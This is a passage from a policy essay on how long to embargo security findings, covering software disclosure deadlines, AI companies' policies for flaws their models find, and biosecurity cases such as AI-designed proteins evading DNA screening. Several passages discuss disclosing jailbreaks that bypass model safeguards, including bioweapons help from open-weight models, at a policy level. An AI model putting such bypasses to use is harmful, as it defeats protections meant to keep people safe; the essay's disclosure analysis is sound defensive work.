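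According to Berkowitz's summary, DeepMind replied that the new process tells researchers early which work they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. DeepMind also said that it follows responsible disclosure (also called coordinated disclosure) policies for security flaws. Such a policy could explain delaying the ChatGPT paper, but not blocking it for good. It doesn't apply to the Gemini comparison, because an unflattering comparison isn't a security flaw that can be patched.

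The claims about individual papers come from unnamed scientists, some of whom were frustrated that they couldn't publish, and outsiders can't read the blocked papers to check whether there was a better reason for blocking them. The six-month embargo is easier to interpret because its reported purpose was to protect Google's competitive position. It is therefore little evidence of how long a security embargo should last, but it shows that a company can also use the word "embargo", and a similar period, for a delay that protects only itself.

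Companies in other industries have hidden worse problems. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

People who publish have interests too. Schneier concedes that researchers want publicity and that some work for companies selling security products. According to a 2007 Bugtraq notice, *seeking comments on disclosure articles*, the security expert Marcus Ranum called disclosure a marketing ploy never really meant to improve security. An AI company can likewise advertise its model by announcing how many flaws the model has found in other companies' software.

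The conflict of interest is probably strongest for capability scores, because the company that runs the test often also sells the model. It is almost as strong for jailbreaks, which suggest that the company's safeguards are weak. When the flaws are in other people's software, the vendor has the reason to stall. Test authors may want to hide bad questions, and platforms may want to hide that their screens fail, though both can also have honest reasons for secrecy. The obvious remedy in all these cases is to let someone without a stake decide when to publish, even if that person might still choose to wait.

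### What early recipients gain

An embargo also gives an advantage to anyone who learns the information early. In 2001, CERT gave vendors 45 days before it told the public, but it told paying subscribers immediately. Levy said a subscription cost $2,500 a year and joked that any attacker with a business name, a P.O. box and a website could buy one. He also doubted that a large group could keep a secret, since details had leaked from smaller ones. He thought open-source developers would probably be left out because their updates reveal the flaw to anyone who reads the code.

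Early recipients can protect themselves while others are still exposed, and a security company among them can have a product ready on the day everyone else finds out. But their customers may also benefit. *Advertising vulnerabilities* describes flaws in widely used internet software that became public in January 2001. Some vendors had heard early enough to start preparing fixes for their customers before the news came out. The partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had a similar lead over organisations outside it.

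Publishing at once would end the privilege of early access to results, but it wouldn't protect everyone equally. A bank with security staff on a night shift can react within hours, while a small clinic may not read the notice for weeks. Simultaneous notice therefore favours those who can act quickly, including attackers.

### The attackers are reading too

The main objection is that publication also informs attackers, sometimes before any defence exists. It became prominent in 2001 after a series of worms, including Code Red, which attacked Microsoft's web server. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, blamed researchers for supplying the instructions and urged them, in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), to stop "providing blueprints for building these weapons". According to ZDNet UK, Ranum had made the same complaint at a security conference the year before,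 saying that full disclosure was creating "armies of script kiddies", unskilled attackers who rely on other people's tools.

The security company eEye had published a detailed description of the flaw that Code Red exploited. In *Can we afford full disclosure of security holes?*, posted on Bugtraq, Smith (2001) asked whether eEye had needed to release so much detail. He thought a widely quoted clean-up cost of $2 billion was "total hype", but pointed out that even one hundredth of that would be $20 million.

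Levy replied that Code Red was based on an earlier worm that exploited a different flaw, and no details of that flaw were public. Code Red also used a more sophisticated method than the one eEye had described, so he saw no sign that the details had helped its author. This is a good answer to Culp's charge about blueprints, but it doesn't show that publication was harmless. Levy accepted that eEye's announcement had triggered the worm's release, and thought Microsoft's less detailed notice was just as likely to have done it. If he was right, leaving out the details might not have prevented the attack.

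Schneier (2008), in *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome*, argues that secrecy rests on three incorrect assumptions: that attackers do no research of their own, that nobody else finds the flaw, and that nothing leaks. He also quotes a Dutch court that blamed the damage on the sale of a flawed NXP chip, not on the paper about it. The ruling may settle who is at fault, but someone deciding when to publish also needs to know how many more attacks will follow. Attackers who could have found a flaw may not have bothered to look, and there is evidence that attacks rise after publication.

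In 2001 Schneier himself opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that are hard to fix and would cause serious harm if exploited, giving air traffic control as an example. He also thought it irresponsible to distribute easy-to-use attack tools. Both objections seem to apply to a reliable way to get help with biological weapons from an open-weight model, because the developer can't repair copies people have downloaded and the method may only require pasting in some text. Levy's defence that disclosure helped people who kept up with security also fails here, because someone exposed to a pathogen has no patch to install.

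Supporters of publication can still ask how long researchers should stay silent. In his message to Bugtraq, Levy challenged his critics to say what researchers should do when a vendor won't cooperate, has stopped maintaining the product or no longer exists. Open-weight models raise the same problem, since copies remain after companies lose interest in them. If nobody discloses that a model's safeguards fail, other companies will keep building products that depend on those safeguards. Once they know about the failure, they can add their own filters without seeing the prompt that bypasses the safeguards.

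## The case for a fixed deadline, as in software security

In software security, the standard answer to Levy's question about the vendor who won't cooperate is a fixed deadline. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, gives a date for publishing the details, and publishes them on that date whether or not a fix exists.

Unlike immediate publication, a fixed deadline gives the vendor time to write a fix before attackers can read about the flaw. It also puts more pressure on the vendor to act than open-ended waiting does. If the finder has promised to wait for a patch, a vendor that ignores the report for a year loses very little, because its customers carry the risk and don't know about it. If the finder has promised to publish after 90 days, the vendor will then have to explain what it did with that time.

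It matters that the finder announces the date at the start, because a vendor knows its own code better than any outsider does. A finder who bargains over each flaw can't easily tell an honest request for more time from stalling. One rule for all vendors leaves less to bargain over and lets them plan their work around it. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the length of the deadline before knowing how hard the flaw is to fix.

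### Where the numbers came from

CERT/CC used to publish only once a fix was available. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced the 45-day rule to readers of Bugtraq in October 2000. CERT/CC thinks 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet, so a shorter deadline wouldn't help much. It sets a deadline rather than waiting for the fix because, in its experience, finders who see no prospect of responsible publication often publish on their own to pressure the vendor. The deadline was therefore partly a promise to finders that the flaws they reported wouldn't be kept secret indefinitely.

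Critics thought 45 days was too long. Government Technology's *CERT Crafts New Policy for Publishing Software Flaws* quoted Allan Paller, a research director at a security training institute, as saying "the bad guys don't need 45 days". Levy called the rule a step in the right direction, although his company often published working attacks while people were still trying to reach the vendor.

Google's security team based its proposed deadline on how long users should go without hearing about a critical flaw, since users who know about it can switch off a service or restrict access to it. In *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure*, Evans, Grosse and colleagues (2010) complained that vendors were using the idea of "responsible" disclosure to delay fixes, sometimes for years, while attackers found the same flaws. They proposed an upper limit of 60 days for a critical flaw in widely used software.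 In a clarification that September, they said they had not meant the limit as a punishment and knew that some fixes would take longer.

That is a different question from CERT/CC's, and a vendor's difficulties don't change the answer to it. In practice, vendors' difficulties seem to have had more influence. Google later added a note to the post saying that its policy moved to 90 days in February 2015, without giving a reason. In the same year Project Zero, Google's flaw-hunting team, introduced a grace period after discussions with vendors, according to Willis (2020), who worked on its policy. A vendor that was going to miss the 90-day deadline could ask for up to 14 more days if it expected to have a fix by then.

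The Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company Trend Micro, buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors. It has generally given vendors 120 days to fix them. In 2022 it added shorter deadlines for flaws that an earlier patch had failed to fix (TechTarget, *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines*, 2022). Vendors get 30 days if the flaw is critical and the programme expects attacks, 60 if it is critical or high-severity but the earlier patch gives some protection, and 90 if it is less severe and no attack seems imminent.

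The programme introduced the shorter deadlines because vendors were shipping what its staff called "placebo" patches, and it was paying for the same bug more than once. Any deadline that stops when a patch appears has this weakness, because the vendor can meet it with a bad patch. Giving less time for the second attempt penalises a bad patch, but it also gives the least time to vendors that have just shown they find the problem difficult.

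### Project Zero changes its rule

Project Zero has changed its rule several times and has been unusually open about what did not work. By January 2020, vendors were meeting the 90-day deadline for 97.7% of the flaws it reported, according to a Project Zero post quoted by Security Magazine. Until then, Project Zero had published early if the vendor patched early. That year it tried waiting until day 90 to publish, even if the vendor released a patch on day 20. It hoped vendors would patch sooner, because each day they saved would give users another day to install the fix before the details came out.

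Willis (2021) reported no significant change in how quickly vendors produced patches despite the incentive. Vendors still worried that Project Zero would publish details before most users had installed the patches. Project Zero therefore separated the time for patching from the time for installation in its 2021 "90+30" rule. Vendors had 90 days to produce a patch, and if they met that deadline, users had another 30 days to install it before Project Zero published the details. If a vendor missed the deadline without a grace period, Project Zero published the details immediately.

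Willis admitted that the additional 30 days would hurt some defenders. Without the details, defenders find it harder to judge how urgent a patch is, check that it works, or write rules that detect an attack. He presented the change as a concession that would make it easier to shorten both periods later, and thought that 84 and 28 days were likely for 2022. Project Zero never made that cut and kept the periods at 90 and 30 days until November 2026.

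In July 2025 Project Zero began publishing an early notice about a week after reporting a flaw. The notice names the vendor and the product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). It is meant for companies that build products from other companies' parts. A chip maker may have fixed its driver while the phone makers that use it have not yet passed on the fix. Willis calls this the "upstream patch gap". A phone maker that sees the notice can ask the chip maker about the fix instead of waiting to hear.

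Willis argued that the notices would not help attackers because they contain no technical details. That is mostly convincing, but a notice reveals that skilled people have just found a vulnerability in a particular product. In 2025 this information narrowed an attacker's search only a little, but it would be more useful to an attacker who can have a capable model examine that product for a few days.

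### The cuts of November 2026

On November 13, 2026, Project Zero gave up the 90+30 rule. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team would publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, fixed or not, with no grace period. The deadline falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. The policy keeps exceptions for flaws under attack, flaws that others have already made public, and vendors who ask for publication. Project Zero will also still make other rare exceptions, like the one it made for the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws.

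Silvanovich's main reason is that AI models help attackers find flaws faster and make it more likely that several people will find the same one. A flaw reported today is therefore more dangerous to users than one reported a year ago. She also argues that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can't negotiate with the vendor over each one. Even agreeing on whether a vendor had fixed a flaw often took several rounds of messages. A rule that counts days from the report requires no such agreement, and both sides can automate it.

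Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later and announced the 30-day and 45-day deadlines for flaws that its Claude models find. Anthropic argues that the old 90-day deadline assumed that people would write fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. It no longer believes either, because models can help write the fix and a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to turn up in another model's search.

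Anthropic kept much more room for discretion than Project Zero did. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days. For a flaw under attack, Anthropic may add 7 days to the 7-day target. It will agree on a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that can only be fixed by changing a technical standard. If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic now aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days, half the previous wait. The new deadlines don't cover findings that no human has reviewed.

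The table shows when details of a serious flaw would come out under each rule if the finder reports it on day 0. It leaves out special cases, such as flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

| Rule | Vendor patches on day 20 | Vendor patches on day 83 | Vendor never patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC, since 2000 | Day 45 | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Day 50 | Day 113 | Day 90 |
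| Project Zero, from November 13, 2026 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, from February 2, 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Project Zero, from January 3, 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Anthropic, from January 1, 2027 | First details on day 20, full technical details on day 50 | Day 30, or day 44 with an extension | Day 30, or day 44 with an extension |

Project Zero's new rule is at first more lenient than the old one for vendors that patch quickly, since the details of a flaw patched on day 20 now stay private until day 90. The team tried the same rule in 2020 and dropped it because vendors did not patch any sooner. This time the limit will fall from 90 days to 60 and then 30, so any improvement is more likely to come from those cuts than from keeping details private until a fixed day.

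### Whether severity should set the date

Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix serious flaws than minor ones. Infosecurity Magazine noted that Project Zero rejects this approach. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity affects how much damage attackers can do with it, but not how likely they are to find it.

Her premise fits a model that searches a program and reports every flaw it finds. It probably fits human attackers less well, since they have reason to look hardest where a flaw would be worth most. If she is right, though, severity doesn't change the best publication date, because it multiplies the harm from waiting and the harm from publishing early by the same factor. If a flaw is ten times as damaging, another day of silence does ten times as much harm when attackers already have the flaw, and so does publishing before there is a patch.

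In CERT/CC's guidance, severity can justify either earlier or later publication. Its policy is that especially serious threats will probably lead it to publish sooner, but its advice on when to depart from a planned date lists severe impact, particularly on safety-critical systems, among the reasons for holding back.

Severity does matter for how vendors order their work. A maintainer with twenty reports and time for five should start with the most serious, and a shorter deadline for serious flaws signals that priority. Anthropic's two deadlines therefore make sense for a company that sends out thousands of reports of mixed importance. Project Zero says it reports only flaws with substantial severity, so it has much less to gain from sorting them. The two policies conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different sets of reports.

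Deadlines based on severity require someone to decide how severe a flaw is. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer can gain 15 days by calling a high-severity flaw medium. Letting Anthropic decide would also be a problem, because the company has acknowledged that Claude rated flaws as more severe than outside reviewers did. Project Zero avoids these disputes by ignoring severity, and for a team that wants to automate its process, avoiding them may be the better reason to do the same.

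### Waiting after the patch

The two organisations also disagree about how long to wait after a patch is out before publishing full technical details. Anthropic is cutting its wait from 45 days to 30, while Project Zero no longer waits. Silvanovich says that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, and that withholding the details may put users at risk by giving them a false sense of secrecy.

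Some of the best evidence for Project Zero's view comes from Anthropic, whose Mythos model turned Firefox patches into working attacks within hours. If an attacker has a model like that, withholding details of the flaw for 30 days after the patch gives users almost no protection.

Not every attacker has such a model, though, and those who do may not study every patch. A detailed public explanation draws attention to a flaw they might have missed. Silvanovich herself calls instant exploitation an imperfect description of how attackers behave. The wait probably still stops some less capable attackers.

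The wait also holds back less capable defenders. A large bank can have its own staff or model analyse the patch, but a small hospital's security team may depend on someone else's explanation to know whether it is urgent. The wait therefore hinders both less capable attackers and less capable defenders, and which group is larger will vary by product. The Record noted in 2021 that updating can take days or weeks in complex corporate networks. A short wait still seems reasonable for software like that, given the risk, but 30 days looks too long for a browser that updates itself within days.

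Anthropic's policy lets the company shorten the wait if the details are already public or would help defenders against attacks in progress, and lengthen it if the patch is unusually hard to deploy.

### What vendors and maintainers say

Before changing its policy, Project Zero consulted the vendors to whom it reports the most flaws. Their main worry was that an immediate cut to the deadline would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also warned that a tight deadline could lead staff to fix a flaw that had a deadline before a worse one that didn't. Some vendors might also decide that they could never meet the deadline and stop trying.

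Project Zero responded by phasing in the cuts over almost 14 months. This deals well with the first worry, provided that vendors use the time, and it should also help with the last one. It does little about the distortion, which gets worse as the deadline gets shorter. Silvanovich hopes that vendors will eventually fix every reported flaw so quickly that the order no longer matters. That may happen at a large software company, but it is a lot to expect while the number of reports is growing.

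Volunteers are in a different position from companies. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that the maintainers of free software "are just going to burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw Project Zero reported to them in 2026 in less than 30 days, except for one that took 31.

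The record shows that 30 days is often enough for a volunteer project to fix a well-reported bug. But Hutchins was talking about exhaustion, and maintainers can meet every deadline for a year and then quit. Project Zero's reports are also unusually clear and easy to reproduce, as Silvanovich says, while a maintainer may be getting dozens of worse ones from other people. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, more than twice the total for 2025. Josh Bressers, who works on disclosure there, told ITPro that security teams are well past the point of being able to "patch faster".

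The same record also weakens the case for cutting the deadline, at least for these projects. Volunteers who already fix flaws within 30 days under a 90-day deadline don't need a threat to make them hurry. A shorter deadline mainly lets their users hear about flaws sooner. It will put pressure on slower vendors, many of which are probably companies with paid staff, for whom the threat makes more sense.

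Anthropic tries to reduce the burden on maintainers by including a suggested patch where it can and agreeing on a pace with them before sending a large batch of reports. This may help a volunteer more than the choice between a 30-day and a 90-day deadline, since the countdown for a flaw starts only when somebody reports it. But flaws waiting in Anthropic's queue are unpatched too, and no deadline applies to them.

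Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys accepted that the vendors' complaint about priorities was fair, but he thought the alternative was "letting attackers set the deadline". If attackers are finding the same flaws within weeks, he is right that keeping a flaw secret for longer protects users less than it used to. How much less depends on how often attackers do this, and neither Project Zero nor Anthropic gave a figure for that when announcing the cuts.

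### Missed deadlines

If a vendor misses the deadline and the finder publishes, the system has worked as designed. A finder who doesn't publish does more damage, because other vendors will notice that the threat to publish was empty.

In June 2026 Garrity, who tracks vulnerabilities for VulnCheck, checked Anthropic's public list of findings against its policy, which then set a 90-day disclosure limit. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, he counted ten undisclosed findings already past the limit and another 168 that would reach it within 30 days. The list had shown the same 27 patched flaws since its launch almost three weeks earlier.

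In its November announcement, five months later, Anthropic said it had still not disclosed some high- and critical-severity flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier, although they were past its deadline. It gave the maintainers 30 more days before it would publish. Those flaws will therefore have stayed private for more than 120 days, four times as long as the new standard for flaws of that severity. Anthropic did not say how many there were or why it had let the deadlines pass.

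On day 90, publishing an unfixed flaw is often worse for that product's users than waiting another week. The benefit of publishing on time goes to users of other products, whose vendors learn that the finder keeps its word. A finder who decides each case separately will keep finding good reasons to wait, and after enough extensions the deadline becomes the open-ended arrangement it was supposed to replace. OpenAI commits to no strict timeline for flaws it finds in other companies' software, so it can't break its word by missing one, but it also gives up most of the threat of publication.

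Garrity also complained that Anthropic's rules made the real date hard to work out. In one part of the policy, Anthropic promised details after 90 days or on release of a patch, whichever came first. In another, it promised full details only after a 45-day wait following the patch. The policy also allowed extensions and included a general right to adjust deadlines. The 2027 version has shorter periods but the same structure. The two promises are consistent if "details" means less than "full technical details", as the table above assumes, but the policy doesn't specify how much Anthropic will publish about a flaw still unpatched on day 30.

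VulnCheck allows 120 days, longer than either organisation, but it grants no extensions and treats any published patch as public disclosure. Vendors can therefore rely on the date, which may make them more likely to act than an earlier deadline that has slipped before. Vendors will probably learn more about Anthropic's 30-day deadline from how it handles its overdue reports than from the text of the policy.

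### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

The 97.7% figure shows that vendors could meet a 90-day limit, but not how long they would have taken without one, because there was no comparable group of flaws without a deadline. Project Zero did say that vendors had become much faster over its first five years, but they had other reasons to improve during that time.

The 2020 trial comes closer to an experiment, because the same team dealt with vendors under a changed rule. The result was discouraging, because vendors didn't respond to the reward for patching early. They may have paid attention only to the final deadline, which stayed the same. If so, shortening the deadline to 60 and then 30 days should have more effect than the trial did, but this will remain a guess until 2027.

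Economists have studied the effect of publicity less directly. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws shared by different numbers of vendors, using time to patch as the measure of quality. It separated the effect of sharing a flaw with a rival in the same market from the effect of sharing it with a company in another market, and found evidence of both effects.

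A company in another market that shares the vendor's flaw can't win over the vendor's customers with a quicker patch, but its own patch or warning may reveal the flaw at a time the vendor can't control. If vendors hurry when such companies are affected, that is some evidence that they respond to the prospect of disclosure. The evidence is indirect because nobody in the study set and announced a disclosure date.

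Research by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute seems to contradict this. Their analysis of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited concluded that publishing attack code before a patch exists gives criminals a head start and does not make companies feel more urgency about fixing the problem, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*.

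This is a stronger objection to immediate publication than to deadlines. A deadline works, if at all, in the weeks before publication, when the vendor can still release a patch first. Once attack code is public, the threat has failed. The study also covers only flaws that attackers went on to exploit, so it leaves out cases in which a vendor patched in time and no attack followed. It does show the harm that may follow a missed deadline when the finder publishes working code, which makes CERT/CC's refusal to publish such code in 2000 look sensible.

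It is reasonable to believe that vendors respond to a credible deadline, because they have an incentive to and this matches the experience of people who report flaws. But these studies give little support for any particular length, and they don't show whether 30 days would protect users better than 45 or 90.

### Which AI results have a vendor

A deadline is a threat to publish, so it works only on someone who can fix the problem. It best suits flaws that a model finds in other people's software, and the policies above were written with such flaws in mind.

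A fixed deadline also suits methods of bypassing a hosted model's safeguards. Users don't have to install the fix, so there is no reason to wait another 30 days after it is released. The customary 90 days were meant for vendors that have to ship updates to customers, and Project Zero and Anthropic now think 90 days is too long even for them. A shorter default, perhaps 30 days with one extension for a company that can show progress, would be easier to defend. Researchers could also publish an early notice, as Project Zero does, to let business customers know that a report is pending without revealing the method.

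A fixed deadline is less well suited to a weakness that many companies' models share and nobody knows how to remove, like the one behind the automated jailbreaks of 2023. It might still lead companies to deploy filters sooner, or to release the next version of an open-weight model sooner.

A capability score can't be patched, so it might be more useful to apply the deadline to the company's own report, since developers have published these reports late. The company would have to publish by a set date, instead of having to repair something before somebody else publishes.

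When test questions are withheld, there is no vendor for a deadline to put pressure on, and setting a date to retire the test would only schedule its replacement. A deadline is only slightly more useful for safety methods that also help attackers. A platform with a known weakness in its screen can work towards a date if a stronger screen exists, but otherwise the deadline only sets when more people learn how to get past the old one.

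## The case for waiting until a defence works

A fixed deadline can run out before the repair is ready. People who consider that risk too high would end the embargo only when a particular defence is in place and someone has checked that it works.

Publishing a result once a defence protects the exposed systems can't give attackers more time to exploit them. The danger is that attackers may get the result some other way during the wait.

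The argument is most persuasive in biology. In *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, Millett (2024) considers flaws in the software that DNA manufacturers use to check orders for dangerous material. He accepts that a countdown to publication might suit an ordinary bug in such a program, if the developer can write and distribute a patch in time. But a flaw that lets someone order dangerous genetic material may take far longer to fix, or may have no fix, and people can't change their biology the way they can change operating systems. Millett also notes that a limited number of companies make most synthetic genes, so someone who finds a flaw can realistically warn the main defenders privately.

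### Spectre and Meltdown

Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory. A malicious program can use those traces to work out data it should not be able to read. Horn, a member of Project Zero, reported these flaws, now known as Spectre and Meltdown, to Intel, AMD and ARM on June 1, 2017 (Horn, 2018).

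Under Project Zero's usual 90-day rule, the details would have come out on August 30, 2017. But Intel sells components, so computer makers and cloud companies had to test and install any defence it produced. Intel (2018) told a US House committee that Google had moved the date to January 9, 2018, after consulting the companies working on defences. Wccftech's *Intel in Hot Water for Hiding Meltdown & Spectre Bugs* reports two extensions, first to January 3 and then to January 9. The final date was 132 days after the original deadline, while a late vendor could normally get at most 14 extra days.

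In its account, Intel mentions no test that the defences had to pass. Google set a date and moved it to suit the work. When companies wanted more time, Google relied on them to say how much they needed.

The secret got out because outside experts noticed that operating system developers were preparing patches for what looked like critical processor flaws, as SecurityWeek reported. The technology site The Register broke the story on January 2, according to Digital Trends' *Intel warned Chinese tech firms of security flaws before telling U.S. government*, and Google published on January 3, 216 days after the first report. Anyone who waits for a defence runs this risk, because a defence protects no one until it is distributed, and outsiders can study it during distribution.

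Losing the last six days probably did little harm, since Intel said significant defences were already in place. At the end of January, though, Intel's engineers were still improving them, and the company planned to change its hardware later in the year.

The narrow circle also had a drawback, because it left out CERT/CC and the US government's computer emergency team, which both learned of the flaws from the public announcement. Intel had planned to brief governments shortly before January 9, but it had already warned some customers, including Chinese technology companies, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Digital Trends summarised. Intel argued that telling critical infrastructure operators sooner would not have produced defences any faster and would have made a leak more likely. Earlier notice probably would not have sped up the writing of patches, but operators could have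 used the time to plan how to install them.

Intel said the industry was not ready to fix the flaw until early January. If so, publication on August 30 would have left users exposed to a publicly known flaw for about four months. Intel had an obvious interest in saying this, but a fix that required processor makers, operating-system developers and cloud companies to work together was unlikely to meet a deadline meant for a single vendor releasing a single patch.

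### The TETRA radio flaws

Police forces, armies and operators of power and transport networks use TETRA, a radio standard that for decades relied on secret encryption methods. Midnight Blue, a security consultancy, reconstructed those methods and found five flaws. It contacted the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre on December 14, 2021, and announced the flaws on July 24, 2023. It released the technical details on August 9, 603 days after first contacting the centre.

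The Dutch centre's guidelines allow six months for flaws in hardware. Disclosure of the TETRA flaws took longer. NLnet, which funded the research, attributes the delay in *TETRA Radio For Critical Comms Is Vulnerable, Researchers Show* (2023) to TETRA's critical uses, the complexity of the repairs and the difficulty of tracking down its many vendors and users.

One flaw was a deliberate weakness in an encryption method, which cut the effective key from 80 bits to 32. That left about four billion possible keys instead of about a trillion trillion, so an ordinary laptop could find the right one in about a minute. Patches existed for some of the other flaws, but for this one Midnight Blue advised users to add end-to-end encryption, which protects a message all the way from sender to recipient, or to assume that anyone could listen. An embargo that lasted until every flaw had a patch would have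 had no foreseeable end.

Midnight Blue instead describes its publication date as a trade-off. More time helped the network owners the company had already reached, but it could reach the others only by making the flaws public. Publication was therefore part of the defence and could not wait until every owner was protected.

Many disclosure policies allow early publication if attackers start exploiting a flaw. That exception would have been little help to TETRA users, because exploitation of most of these flaws is hard or impossible to detect. Midnight Blue had no firm evidence of attacks and warned readers not to take this as reassurance.

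According to iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms*, the same researchers reported flaws in the recommended defence, TETRA's end-to-end encryption, in 2025. They had examined it partly because users were relying on it to remedy the earlier flaws. Anyone who had certified in 2023 that the defence worked would have been at least partly wrong.

### The botulinum toxin

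In October 2013 researchers, most of them at California's health department, reported what they believed was the first new type of botulinum toxin in 40 years. Botulinum toxins paralyse by blocking nerve signals. Doctors had antitoxins for the seven known types but apparently not for this one. The researchers therefore published the discovery and withheld the toxin's gene sequence, so that nobody could make it before an effective antitoxin existed, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*. (CIDRAP is a University of Minnesota centre that covers infectious disease.)

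The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* planned to add the sequence once someone had developed an antitoxin, as Branswell reported in *Scientific American*. This is the clearest condition in any of these cases, because it tied the sequence's release to one product. The virologist Ron Fouchier, who had led disputed research on H5N1 flu, thought the researchers could have waited for the antitoxin before publishing anything, and asked, "Why rush now?" David Hooper, the journal's deputy editor, replied that the discovery was important enough for other scientists to know about.

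Scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the University of Wisconsin later concluded that the toxin was less of a threat than the first reports suggested, CIDRAP reported. Their paper, *A Novel Botulinum Neurotoxin, Previously Reported as Serotype H*, describes the toxin as a hybrid of two known types and says the existing type A antitoxin neutralises it. The government already had a working antitoxin in its emergency stockpile, Connecticut Public reported about 14 months after the discovery in *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014).

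The journal had been waiting for a new drug, but a better condition for publishing would have been for a qualified laboratory to show that an existing antitoxin worked. Secrecy can delay such a test because fewer laboratories have what they need to run it.

The government's influence on the decision is also unclear. In Medical Xpress' *US researchers withhold data in botulism study* (2013), lead researcher Stephen Arnon said his team decided after consulting the US government. But Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, wrote that the consultation produced no recommendation to withhold the sequence and no conditions on publication. If the researchers set the condition themselves, no outside body was responsible for checking whether it still made sense.

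### The protein-design study

DNA manufacturers screen orders for genes that encode dangerous proteins. In late 2023 Microsoft researchers found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of such proteins that the screening missed. The researchers followed the practice for unpatched software flaws and worked confidentially for 10 months with manufacturers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. They delayed public disclosure until protective measures were in place and widely adopted, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*.

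Bruce Wittmann, who did much of the technical work, said on a Microsoft Research podcast that all the major screening platforms had patched the vulnerability within a week or two. The first test used altered versions of a single toxin, so the team expanded it to 72 proteins to find out whether the patches worked more generally. The team alerted manufacturers worldwide in about July 2024, posted a preprint in December and published the full paper in *Science* on October 2, 2025.

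The defence was ready about 15 months before the paper appeared in *Science*. Wittmann said the team had spent one and a half to nearly two years deciding what to publish and how. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work.

*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, gives the patched tools' average detection rate as 97%. This figure covers only the altered proteins that computer predictions rated as more likely to keep their original function. The full set contained roughly 76,000 designs, according to *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* in Science News. The team didn't make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

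Whether 97% is good enough depends on how often people try to get past the screening. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people had tried to produce malicious proteins. This helps the case for waiting, because a few more months of secrecy do little harm when hardly anyone is attacking. Software maintainers can't assume that waiting is as safe, because their products face attacks all the time.

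The team itself judged when the defence was ready. One member, Diggans, also chaired the manufacturers' consortium. People in his position know better than any outsider whether companies have installed a patch, but they have an interest in saying their screening works.

At a National Academies workshop, Diggans said that the least risk-tolerant reviewers can have outsized influence because authors keep removing information until every reviewer is satisfied. If everyone must agree before a result is published, the publication date depends on when the most cautious person agrees.

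IBBIS, the biosecurity nonprofit where Millett works, now controls the restricted data and software, and Microsoft has given it an endowment to do so indefinitely. The terms provide for release "when risks subside" and for a successor if IBBIS can't continue. The release has no set date, and Microsoft's account doesn't specify what would show that the risks had subsided.

Even the 97% figure will go out of date. Diggans would like someone to repeat the study every six months, because the design tools it used were already two years old when the paper came out.

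| Case | Defenders told | What the wait was for | Who judged | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre and Meltdown | June 1, 2017 | Defences from several companies | Google, after consulting them | Outsiders noticed the patches, and Google published after 216 days |
| TETRA | December 14, 2021 | Time for as many owners as possible to act | Midnight Blue, working with the Dutch centre | Full details on a chosen date, after 603 days |
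| Botulinum toxin | October 2013, by publication | A new antitoxin | The researchers and the journal | Scientists found that an old antitoxin worked, by December 2014 |
| Protein design | From late 2023 | Widely adopted patches | The research team | Preprint in December 2024, though IBBIS still restricts some data |

### Waiting without naming a defence

OpenAI's open-ended rule for flaws in other companies' software is looser than any of these arrangements. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) says the company expects its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, which might take more time and closer collaboration to fix properly.

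In November 2026 Anthropic and Project Zero reached the opposite conclusion from the same improvement in AI models and shortened their deadlines. OpenAI's reasoning makes sense for a flaw like Spectre, where many companies have to coordinate redesigns, but it is a poor reason to give a vendor unlimited time to fix a routine bug.

### How a condition can fail

The risk of waiting is that the defence never arrives. Millett objects to countdowns partly because some biological flaws may have no patch, but waiting for a patch in those cases means keeping the flaw secret for good. He proposes that finders discuss such flaws with toolmakers, policymakers and biosecurity professionals, who could then look for another kind of protection. This can work when the people who need to know are few and easy to identify, which TETRA's users were not.

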